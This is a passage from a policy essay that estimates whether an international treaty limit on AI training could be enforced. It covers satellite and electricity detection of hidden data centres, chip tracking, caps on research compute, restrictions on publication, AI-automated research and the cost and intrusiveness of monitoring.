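It is optimistic to regard chip tracking as sufficient, given how many chips smugglers have already taken into China. But that smuggling is only weak evidence against tracking, because nobody followed those chips from the factory. If tracking works, inspectors need to search only for chips made before the treaty, a stock that can't grow and slowly wears out; otherwise, they also have to keep searching for new chips indefinitely.

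Of these tasks, only finding hidden capacity fails as projects shrink, because authorities already know where to find monitored chips and new ones. Yet most of the effort in the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed goes into watching known chips.

### What a hidden site looks like from outside

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also counts detectability among the advantages of policing compute, but this advantage shrinks with the size of the site:

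| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible | Data centres drawing at least this much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers on a fairly small building | 335 to 1,325 worldwide |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital, hotel or supermarket | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 100 kW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

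Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so cooling equipment is the clearest sign of a data centre. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs the kind of cooling usually found on much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. The cooling for 1,000 H100-equivalents doesn't stand out, and a site with 100 has no distinguishing features visible from outside.

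The 10 MW figure comes from a single study, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four of the smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. The sample had none between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's real limit could be as low as about 3,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a larger effort might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do more than open research shows.

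Electricity records provide a separate clue, because data centres draw power steadily day and night while most businesses don't. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which use up to 500 MW. A hidden cluster that draws 100 kW is one of millions of ordinary commercial customers. If inspectors started with a million similar sites and could rule out 99 percent from records alone, they would still have 10,000 to visit, about fourteen times the number of nuclear facilities that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors.

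These methods also need different amounts of cooperation. Any country with satellites can photograph another's buildings, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as an independent check on permits and company announcements. Aircraft need permission to fly over the site, and electricity records have to come from the local utility. A government running the hidden project could withhold both.

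All of this assumes that the owner makes no effort to hide the project, which is unlikely for someone breaking a treaty. If the owner does hide it, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They call this part of their analysis very uncertain. Barten and Koopmanschap's summary for general readers, *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), says that a pause seems enforceable while a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that concealment may raise this number. For a determined state, the safer assumption is the higher end of the 10,000 to 100,000 range.

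The smaller a secret project is, the more organisations inspectors also have to suspect. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s cost about $300 million, which limits the suspects to states and large companies, but thousands of organisations could afford the roughly $3 million that 100 H100s cost.

### Chips without a known owner

Inspectors could also start from sales records and try to trace all the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which Epoch AI has traced to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

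The owner of a chip can be known even when the building that houses it is not. Epoch AI has located the facilities that hold only about 15 percent of the chips, partly because it looked for the largest sites. Its staff said, in a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that many data centres below 100 MW could together provide significant computing power. A 100 MW site holds roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, so many chips can be missing from the public record without being part of a secret project. Most of these sites are probably undocumented because nobody found them interesting enough to write about.

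Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the remaining chips to their owners, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat this number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The bound offers little reassurance, because a million chips are enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000.

Governments with access to company records could do much better than outside researchers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, relies on this in *AI 2040: Plan A*, its scenario of a treaty between the United States and China. The group estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, about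 99 percent of AI computing is in large data centres that owners could declare.

Public data can't confirm either figure, and the group itself is unsure. Its follow-up post, *Plan A*, says team members had different intuitions about secret projects. A reader's comment on the post quotes the group's more detailed estimate for a Chinese government that began diverting chips a year before the deal. The group is 80 percent confident that such a government could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The central estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is so large because the scenario assumes a much bigger world stock than today's. That figure leaves out the chance that someone finds the project later.

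If 1.5 percent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count were hidden, that would be about 300,000 chips, or thirty clusters of 10,000. Finding the other 98.5 percent would be an exceptional result by the standards of most law enforcement, but it would still leave enough hardware for a serious secret programme.

### Which limits inspectors could check

Four of the eight proposals would forbid training above a compute threshold: the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues; *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre; and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues. Their thresholds differ by up to a factor of a thousand.

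The last column of the table shows how quickly a hidden site with 10,000 chips could reach each forbidden level if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 percent of an H100's sixteen-bit peak.

| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Training needs approval or a licence above | Hardware needs monitoring or a licence above | Time for 10,000 hidden chips to reach the forbidden level |
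|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents | 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given | 29 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 100 H100-equivalents | 8 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 1,000 H100-equivalents | 8 years |

The looser ceilings are far easier to enforce. A site small enough to escape a satellite search would need eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and somebody would probably notice it in that time. The same site would reach the draft treaty's ceiling in about three days. But all three hardware limits are well below the size that inspectors can reliably find, so even the looser proposals depend on owners declaring their chips or on authorities tracing the chips through records.

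An easily enforced ceiling on training compute is of little use if a dangerous model can be trained below it. Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to revise their ceiling regularly. The panel would track how models score on a broad set of tests, and lower the ceiling when a model reached a given score with less compute than before. This would account for more efficient training methods that developers use openly, but not for those a secret project kept to itself, so the ceiling would also need a safety margin.

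### How long before a hidden site is enough

The earlier formula for how long a limit lasts also works for hidden sites of a known size. The numbers here are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that a dangerous model needs *D* = 10^27 FLOP today, about twice what xAI used for Grok 4, that the need falls by a factor *g* each year, and that a hidden project can perform *C* FLOP in one training run. The safety margin is then *D* / *C*, and it lasts this many years:

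   *t = ln(D / C) / ln(g)*

Ten thousand chips running for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so *D* / *C* is about 29. With a threefold yearly fall, *t* is 3.4 / 1.1, or 3.1 years. The table gives the result for other sizes and rates. Threefold and tenfold are within the range researchers have measured for language models, and 1.3-fold represents a case where research restrictions have made progress very slow.

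| Hidden chips | FLOP in 100 days | Years if the need falls 1.3-fold a year | 3-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 13 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 22 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 30 | 7.3 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 5.5 × 10^22 | 37 | 8.9 | 4.3 |

At the threefold rate, the limit would last about nine years if inspectors could find every group of more than 16 chips, as the draft treaty requires, but only one year if a state could hide 100,000 chips. Better detection adds the most time when something else is already slowing progress. If inspectors could find sites a tenth the size, the limit would last almost nine years longer at the 1.3-fold rate, about two years longer at the threefold rate, and only one year longer at the tenfold rate.

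Nobody knows the true value of *D*, and a tenfold error in it shifts the answer by the same number of years as a tenfold change in the size of site that inspectors can find:

| Training compute needed today | 10,000 chips, 3-fold fall | 10,000 chips, 10-fold fall | 16 chips, 3-fold fall | 16 chips, 10-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | already enough | already enough | 4.7 years | 2.3 years |
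| 10^26 FLOP | 1.0 | 0.5 | 6.8 | 3.3 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 3.1 | 1.5 | 8.9 | 4.3 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 5.2 | 2.5 | 11.0 | 5.3 |
| 10^29 FLOP | 7.3 | 3.5 | 13.1 | 6.3 |

The low end of the range matters for narrow dangers, such as a model that designs pathogens. According to Scher and colleagues, the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If a similar amount of compute and the right data could produce a pathogen-designing model, a hidden site with 10,000 chips could train it in about two weeks. Superintelligence may need far more compute than anyone has yet used, so the high end is more relevant to it.

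The calculation leaves out some factors that would help an enforcer. It assumes the hidden project uses the best methods in the world. If its methods are two years out of date, every figure rises by two years. The calculation also counts only the final training run, though a real project would also need chips for experiments and failed attempts.

Other omissions help the violator. A run doesn't have to end after 100 days. If *S* is the number of operations the site can perform in a year, a project that waits *t* years before starting its run will finish after:

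   *t + (D / S) × g^(−t)*

A project that starts later can use better methods and so needs a shorter run. It finishes earliest if the run lasts 1 / ln(*g*) years, which is five months at the tenfold rate, eleven months at the threefold rate and almost four years at the 1.3-fold rate. With 10,000 chips and the 1.3-fold rate, a run of this length would let the project finish after 6.6 years instead of 13. At the tenfold rate, choosing the best run length saves only about two weeks. Slowing research therefore gains less time against a patient violator than the table suggests, though the violator would have to keep a large site secret for years.

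Chips also keep getting more efficient, which shrinks the power draw and the cooling that give a site away. If energy efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, as it has in the past, a 10 MW site will hold 20,000 H100-equivalents after 2.7 years and 100,000 after nine. When inspectors can find sites above a fixed power draw, the amount of computing they can miss grows by a factor *h* of about 1.3 each year:

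   *t = ln(D / C) / (ln(g) + ln(h))*

For the site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today, this cuts the time from 3.1 years to 2.5 at the threefold rate, and from 13 years to 6.5 at the 1.3-fold rate. The cut applies only if new chips keep reaching hidden sites, which is a good reason to prioritize tracking new chips over searching for old ones.

The AI Futures Project is more hopeful, even about a much larger hidden stock. Under the illustration's assumptions, 300,000 hidden chips working together could perform 10^27 FLOP in a little over three months. But the group calculates that a secret project with the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, and gain a decisive advantage over its rivals. That goal is much harder than training one model of a given size. The group also guesses that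 ten times less computing for research makes such an explosion about six times slower, and its plan restricts algorithmic progress so that fewer new ideas reach the hidden project. A decade may therefore be a realistic estimate for a secret race to superintelligence, but secretly building one dangerous tool would probably take far less time.

### People and paperwork

Inspectors can look for the people involved as well as the building. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and note that earlier agreements have used both. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still work if a developer divided training among many small sites, which would make physical searches much harder.

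Whistleblowing becomes less likely as projects shrink, because fewer people know about them. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 1 percent chance of reporting the project in a given year. A project with 200 people has a 13 percent chance of staying secret for one year and almost no chance of staying secret for three. A project with ten people has a 90 percent chance of staying secret for one year and a 74 percent chance for three. A ruthless state could reduce each person's chance of reporting to well below 1 percent, while rewards or offers of asylum could raise it.

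Paper records can reveal very small purchases. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to identify at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had obtained between July 2025 and January 2026. The buyers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts. A satellite search could not find so few chips. C4ADS also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. But the investigators could only count purchases that left a public record, so we don't know what share they missed.

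Epoch AI's central assumption is that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling in general. It also points out that catching a repeat offender exposes earlier deals. Treaty inspectors would benefit in the same way, because one arrested dealer could lead them to several hidden clusters. Data centres also need many specialised parts besides chips, whose suppliers keep records.

Once officials have a suspect site, they need the right to enter it. Under the draft treaty, intelligence agencies and police would combine supply records, power data and tip-offs, and inspectors could demand access at short notice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also recommends checking the design of a data centre that its owner has declared against the finished building, as nuclear inspectors do with nuclear facilities. This would help to rule out hidden rooms.

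Together these methods could probably find many sites smaller than 10,000 H100-equivalents, but no public evidence shows how much smaller. The most useful comparison is with nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports that the strongest inspection systems have had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious cheating. Earlier, weaker systems missed some major violations. This record suggests that well-funded inspectors with strong legal powers can detect serious cheating, but it includes few attempts and leaves out any violations that remain secret.

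### How much doubt to accept

No search can prove that nothing is hidden. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) concludes from nuclear history that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. That advice is sensible for most weapons, since a few undeclared missiles rarely decide a war. It is hard to follow if, as Scher and colleagues believe, a single secret project could lead to human extinction.

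In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating how many inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests would need. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay for War on the Rocks, argues that each side's number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept, not a finding from seismology. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspections.

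Governments could strike a similar bargain on AI by setting the hardware limit at a size inspectors can find and leaving smaller clusters alone. A limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents would exempt almost every university and most companies. But if a dangerous model needs 10^27 FLOP today and that requirement falls threefold each year, the owner of a cluster just under the limit could train one within about three years without hiding anything.

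## Slowing the fall by capping computing and restricting research

Premise 5 is that nobody can stop the fall in training costs at its source. In the illustration with 10,000 hidden chips, a limit lasted about three years when the computing needed fell threefold a year, and 13 years when it fell 1.3-fold. Slowing the fall from threefold to 1.3-fold a year means preventing about three quarters of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, and slowing it from tenfold means preventing almost nine tenths. Governments could try to do this by limiting researchers' computing for experiments or by forbidding some research.

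### Improvements that needed little computing

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) tested how much a cap on computing would achieve by itself. He listed 36 improvements to pre-training that developers had used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in the earlier models these two were based on. For each, he estimated how many operations the experiments in the original paper took and how fast the researchers' hardware was. He then counted how many of the 36 would have fitted under caps of different sizes.

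| Improvement | What it does | Operations in the experiments | Hardware speed, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits rare words into common fragments | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of today's language models | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps numbers inside the model at a stable size | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.15 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads a model's memory across many chips | Negligible | 51 |
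| FlashAttention (2022) | Moves less data around inside each chip | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.6 |

A single H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed could repeat every experiment in the Transformer paper in about 28 hours.

Researchers could still have developed about half of the 36 improvements under a cap of eight H100s, and about half under a cap on total operations at the level of GPT-2's training, roughly 10^21 FLOP. Both caps are stricter than the draft treaty's limits on unmonitored work. Nine improvements took almost no computing to develop, because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation and researchers could check them with a very short run. Some of these, such as ZeRO, still need many chips at once, so a cap on hardware would block them but a cap on total operations would not.

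If the half that a cap blocked would have produced half of the progress, a threefold yearly fall would become a 1.7-fold fall, and a limit would last about twice as long. The true delay could be shorter, since researchers with little computing would stop unpromising runs earlier and use their chips for longer. They might also turn to methods that work well on small machines, which are what a violator with a few hidden chips needs. A cap also applies to each group separately, so a thousand small groups that published their results could still learn from one another.

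A cap may also do more than this. Peter Barnett could count only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts, many later tests on larger models, and methods that companies keep secret. Among the improvements that took a significant amount of computing, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing a dollar of hardware buys grew 1.3-fold. If that continued until 2028, a typical improvement would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, over sixty times the number the draft treaty leaves unregistered. But this growth may reflect how much computing researchers had rather than how much they needed, because groups with more hardware ran larger experiments.

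Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. For the same reason, he expects American export controls to do little to slow research on training methods in rival countries. DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 improvements he catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, although he warns that developers tend to cite their own work.

### Methods that only pay off in large models

The case for caps is stronger if, as Gundlach and colleagues found, most of the measured algorithmic progress comes from a few methods whose advantage grows with scale. A cap on the size of training runs would then stop much of that progress without banning any ideas. Researchers may also need large runs to find out which ideas work. Epoch AI's Anson Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements look good in small runs but disappoint in large ones. Ho adds that teaching a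 model as small as GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time, though the technique became very important for models the size of GPT-4.

This is a good reason to expect a cap to slow improvement in the best models. A cap does less to keep a fixed capability out of reach, because a violator can use every method published before the cap. Discovering a new method that helps only at large scale may also not require large experiments. The Transformer is the best-known example of such a method, and its inventors used less computing than a hidden cluster of 16 H100s could perform in two hours. DeepMind used much more to work out the right balance between model size and amount of text, because it trained over 400 models. A cap would probably do more to stop researchers from confirming that a method works at scale than to stop them from thinking of it.

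A cap would do even less to slow the search for better training data. Patel and Han found their 12-fold gain from newer text using training runs of at most 10^19 FLOP. Sixteen H100s at 40 percent of peak speed could complete a run of that size in 26 minutes, or about 20,000 such runs in a year.

### What the draft treaty would forbid

Peter Barnett cautions that his results don't prove that algorithmic progress is impossible to manage. He thinks caps would need legal rules alongside them, and the draft treaty he co-wrote contains some. It would restrict research on making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on training across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips and ways of making them. Officials would classify this research as either prohibited or controlled, and scientists could continue controlled research under monitoring. Member states could not fund,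 host, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

Scher and colleagues want these rules because sudden discoveries, as well as steady progress, could reduce the computing needed. By one estimate, the Transformer alone cut it 7.2-fold, equal to almost two years of progress at the threefold rate. Inspectors might get no warning of another such jump. Scher and colleagues also worry that approaches unlike today's might need far less computing, so they leave room to restrict work on, for example, AI modelled on the brain.

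To check compliance, each country would set up an agency that stayed in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields, punished violations and received reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where people with relevant experience worked, and place auditors in high-risk organisations such as former AI companies. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum, and no contract could require their silence. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized training runs the treaty allows, which would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

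Incentives could supplement penalties in enforcing restrictions on research. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs, and Scher and colleagues suggest similar incentives for AI researchers who would lose their jobs under a treaty.

### How many people officials would have to watch

The plan depends on few people being able to advance the frontier. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named in reports on six leading models, got 2,708, and raised this to about 5,000 to allow for other companies. They think hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, estimated that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with an enormous computing budget to build a frontier model.

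These figures are good evidence about who could run a very expensive project, but much weaker evidence about who could find a better method using eight chips. Eight chips would have been enough for researchers to find half of the improvements Peter Barnett catalogued. Eight people wrote the Transformer paper, and volunteers set many of the records in the NanoGPT speedrun. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Officials could plausibly interview 5,000 people a year, but interviewing everyone who might discover something useful would be a far larger and more intrusive programme.

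Research restrictions could still slow progress without reaching every group. Improvements build on earlier ones, and at present every group can read what the others have found. If open publication stopped, a hidden team would have to discover for itself what it could otherwise have learned from thousands of other people. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start by restricting funding and publication, since most researchers want to keep their jobs and obey the law. Voluntary restraint also has some precedent, as biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed not to perform certain dangerous recombinant DNA experiments. Nobody has measured how much research restrictions would slow AI, so the 1.3-fold rate remains an assumption.

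### Bomb designs and codes

The nearest American precedent for restricting publication is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under this law, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if they work privately and have never seen a classified document. In 1979 the government used the law to get a federal judge to block a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, said he had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The judge's order held for about six months, until a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government then dropped the case as moot, and the magazine published the article. The Supreme Court therefore never ruled on whether such a law violates freedom of speech.

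The government failed to keep that secret, but controls on materials made up for the leak. Hydrogen bombs did not spread to small groups, because anyone who wants one still needs plutonium or enriched uranium and a fission bomb to set it off. Restrictions on AI research have to protect the controls on chips instead, because a published training method can directly reduce the number of chips a developer needs, whereas a published bomb design does little to reduce the uranium a builder needs.

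Cryptography is a closer match, because a new code, like a new training method, is a piece of mathematics that anyone can run on an ordinary computer. The United States treated strong encryption as a weapon under its arms export rules, and Scher and colleagues note that it also placed hundreds of secrecy orders on cryptography patents. The export rules limited what companies sold abroad, but in 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program that soon spread around the world. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's code as a book, which the export rules did not cover. In 1996 a federal court ruled that computer code is speech, and the government moved most encryption to milder rules.

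Both precedents come from a country with strong protections for speech, and the two governments that matter most to an AI treaty could be stricter if they thought extinction was at stake. Encryption also had powerful commercial supporters, and forbidden AI research would probably have some too. Judging by the outcomes, governments can delay the spread of a method for years when it is hard to reproduce independently, but a single public release can end the delay.

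### Secret programmes and harmless research

A state may break the rules itself. *The Closing Window* points out that governments unwilling to let inspectors into military data centres may also be unwilling to open their classified research programmes. Other countries would then suspect a secret violation whether or not there was one. Researchers could also move to a country that refused to track them. There are few leading experts, so foreign intelligence agencies might notice if several dozen of them stopped publishing and moved to the same city. A programme that trained its own young scientists would be much harder to notice. Scher and colleagues also concede that a few researchers with common hardware might escape attention.

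Officials would also have trouble separating dangerous research from harmless work. The inventors of the Transformer built it for machine translation and tested it mainly on English, German and French. The researchers who brought byte-pair encoding to language models also wanted to improve translation. An exemption for applications such as translation could therefore have let both methods through. FlashAttention speeds up any Transformer, whether it reads medical scans or helps design weapons. Officials would recognise such methods more easily today, but they would still have to guess what a project might discover. They would stop much useful work in medicine and engineering if they were cautious, and otherwise let through some of the methods that a limit most needs to suppress.

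### When AI systems do the research

All of these checks depend on people doing the research. If models can do it, inspectors learn very little from interviewing scientists and following their careers, and there may be nobody to report violations. A ban on large training runs doesn't stop models from doing research either, because proposing methods, writing code and analysing results need only inference. Only the experiments need training runs, and most of those can be small.

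Small sites could also use AI to research training methods. A cluster of 16 H100s running an open-weight model like DeepSeek-R1 at a tenth of peak speed could generate about 20,000 tokens a second, enough for 200 copies each generating 100 tokens a second. R1 is too weak to replace a skilled researcher, but a better model of similar size would fit on the same chips. Inspectors would have to distinguish this research from ordinary programming.

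When Scher and colleagues drafted the treaty in 2025, existing models did not seem capable enough to advance AI research substantially on their own. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on an expert workshop held that July, some observers expected full automation, while others expected only a mundane extension of existing software tools. The evidence from 2026 favours those who expected a large effect, at least in one company.

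METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on internal data and about fifteen interviews, concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measurement, an index of test scores, gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

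That guess matters, because hiring more staff or buying more chips could also have sped up the work. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Progress from better methods and data must then have more than doubled in speed, since progress from extra compute did not accelerate. If the two had contributed equally before, progress from methods and data would have had to triple in speed. A threefold yearly fall in the computing needed would become a 27-fold fall, and the limit in the 10,000-chip illustration would last one year instead of three.

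The estimated factor, however, dropped to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, either because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because its rivals tune their models more closely to the tests. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration shows up clearly only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check how much the hidden data support the conclusion.

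Anthropic's statements moved towards METR's figure during the year. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, described by Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it gave a central estimate just below two and called a factor above two plausible. METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is a doubling of the earlier pace, plausibly caused by AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from the METR report that Anthropic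 has already met this threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

These measurements are more persuasive than the staff surveys companies relied on earlier. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an Anthropic report for its small survey and vague questions, and warned that researchers are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

### What could hold automated research back

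Models are still much weaker at some parts of research than at others. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the skills public models need for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), training has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful. Researchers need this kind of judgement to choose which question to study.

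A slow step like that can limit the whole process. A commenter on a post by METR's Thomas Kwa describes a researcher who spends half the working day writing code. If nothing speeds up the other half, even instant coding would at most double the researcher's output. This limit would matter less to a violator looking for better training data or faster code, because a short experiment can test such changes, and current models do best at problems whose solutions can be checked quickly.

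Epoch AI's economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, identifies a limit that would remain even if models could do every task. Two research teams that write the same paper have produced only one paper's worth of progress. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work among them and combine the results, so Trammell proposes that the scarcer of two quantities sets the pace:

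   *useful research = min(research effort available, research effort that can run in parallel)*

Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and more chips do not shorten that wait. A million copies of the same model may repeat each other's ideas and mistakes. If the ability to use more researchers at once improves as fast as their number grows, automated research could still set off an intelligence explosion as quickly as standard models predict. If that ability improves more slowly, the explosion comes later, and if it improves very slowly, research speeds up once but does not keep accelerating. Trammell expects an explosion anyway and says researchers have barely studied which case is right.

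METR's team, however, reported observing no bottleneck that would clearly stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis. That finding concerns a company with a vast amount of computing, whereas a hidden project would have to split a few chips between running its AI researchers and testing their ideas.

In standard models of automated research, doubling all the research done so far multiplies training efficiency by 2^r, and the feedback becomes explosive if *r* is greater than 1. Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's Ho thinks they are biased downward by assuming a threefold yearly efficiency gain, when the true one is nearer to tenfold, and biased upward by crediting researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. On balance, Ho leans against a very rapid explosion but gives about a 15 percent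 chance to a 100,000-fold efficiency gain within a year of automating AI research. In the earlier illustration, where a dangerous model needs 10^27 FLOP today, a gain of that size would put one within reach of 16 hidden chips in about ten months.

A cap on computing would therefore help most against automated research that depends on large experiments, and research restrictions would help most while people still do the research. Governments may not have long to impose these limits before that changes. If open-weight models continue to follow the best closed ones by a few months, then sometime in 2027 anyone may be able to download models about as useful for research as those METR studied at Anthropic. A treaty signed after that would have to control what people do with models they already have.

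## How intrusive monitoring would have to become

The argument's first conclusion is that a lasting limit on AI needs ever more intrusive monitoring. As dangerous projects come to need fewer chips, officials have to check smaller groups of chips, which more people own. How bad that would be depends on whom officials watch, what they learn and how soon they have to start monitoring the next group of owners.

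### From data centres to living rooms

Monitoring would start with large data centres. At most about 1,325 sites worldwide draw 10 MW or more, and their owners are companies and governments. Inspectors would learn which models each owner trains and who its customers are. These are valuable trade secrets, but they reveal little about anyone's private life. Ten inspectors at every site, at $200,000 each per year, would cost about $2.7 billion a year, or about 1 percent of what buyers were spending on AI chips at the end of 2025.

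Monitoring would next have to extend to server racks. Up to 30,000 data centres draw at least 100 kW, enough to run 100 H100s, and many belong to universities, hospitals and banks. Inspectors there would see unpublished research and perhaps patients' records. Inspecting 30,000 sites four times a year, at $10,000 a visit, would cost $1.2 billion annually.

A group of 16 H100-equivalents is now only four or five chips, which a film studio or an architect might own. Epoch AI attributes 3.36 million chips to smaller companies and unknown owners. If these were in servers of eight chips each, inspectors would have 420,000 servers to check, and yearly visits at $2,000 per server would cost $840 million a year. Health inspectors already visit more kitchens than that without suspecting anyone of a crime, but server inspections could be more intrusive because they might involve looking through the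 owner's files.

Extending monitoring to consumer graphics cards would be a much bigger step. Manufacturers ship over 30 million cards for desktop computers a year, so if people keep them for five years, about 150 million are in use. Inspectors could not visit that many homes, so governments would have to require the cards to block large training jobs or report what their owners were running. Nvidia tried something similar in 2021, when it sold a gaming card with a limiter that halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released software that switched the limiter off, and by 2022 outside programmers had defeated the versions on later cards too. A better blocker might add little to the price of a card, but police would have to enforce penalties for removing it.

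Researchers are a partial exception to this order, because under the draft treaty officials would interview them from the start and learn about their unpublished ideas, jobs and colleagues. Interviewing 5,000 researchers a year at $10,000 each would cost only $50 million, while following them day and night would cost $15 billion, assuming twenty officers per researcher at $150,000 each.

The table extends the earlier illustration, in which a dangerous model needs 10^27 FLOP today and a violator runs its chips for 100 days. It shows how many years it would take until each kind of hardware is enough, depending on how fast the required compute falls.

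| Hardware | 1.3-fold fall a year | 3-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 30 years | 7.3 | 3.5 |
| One H100 | 48 | 11 | 5.5 |
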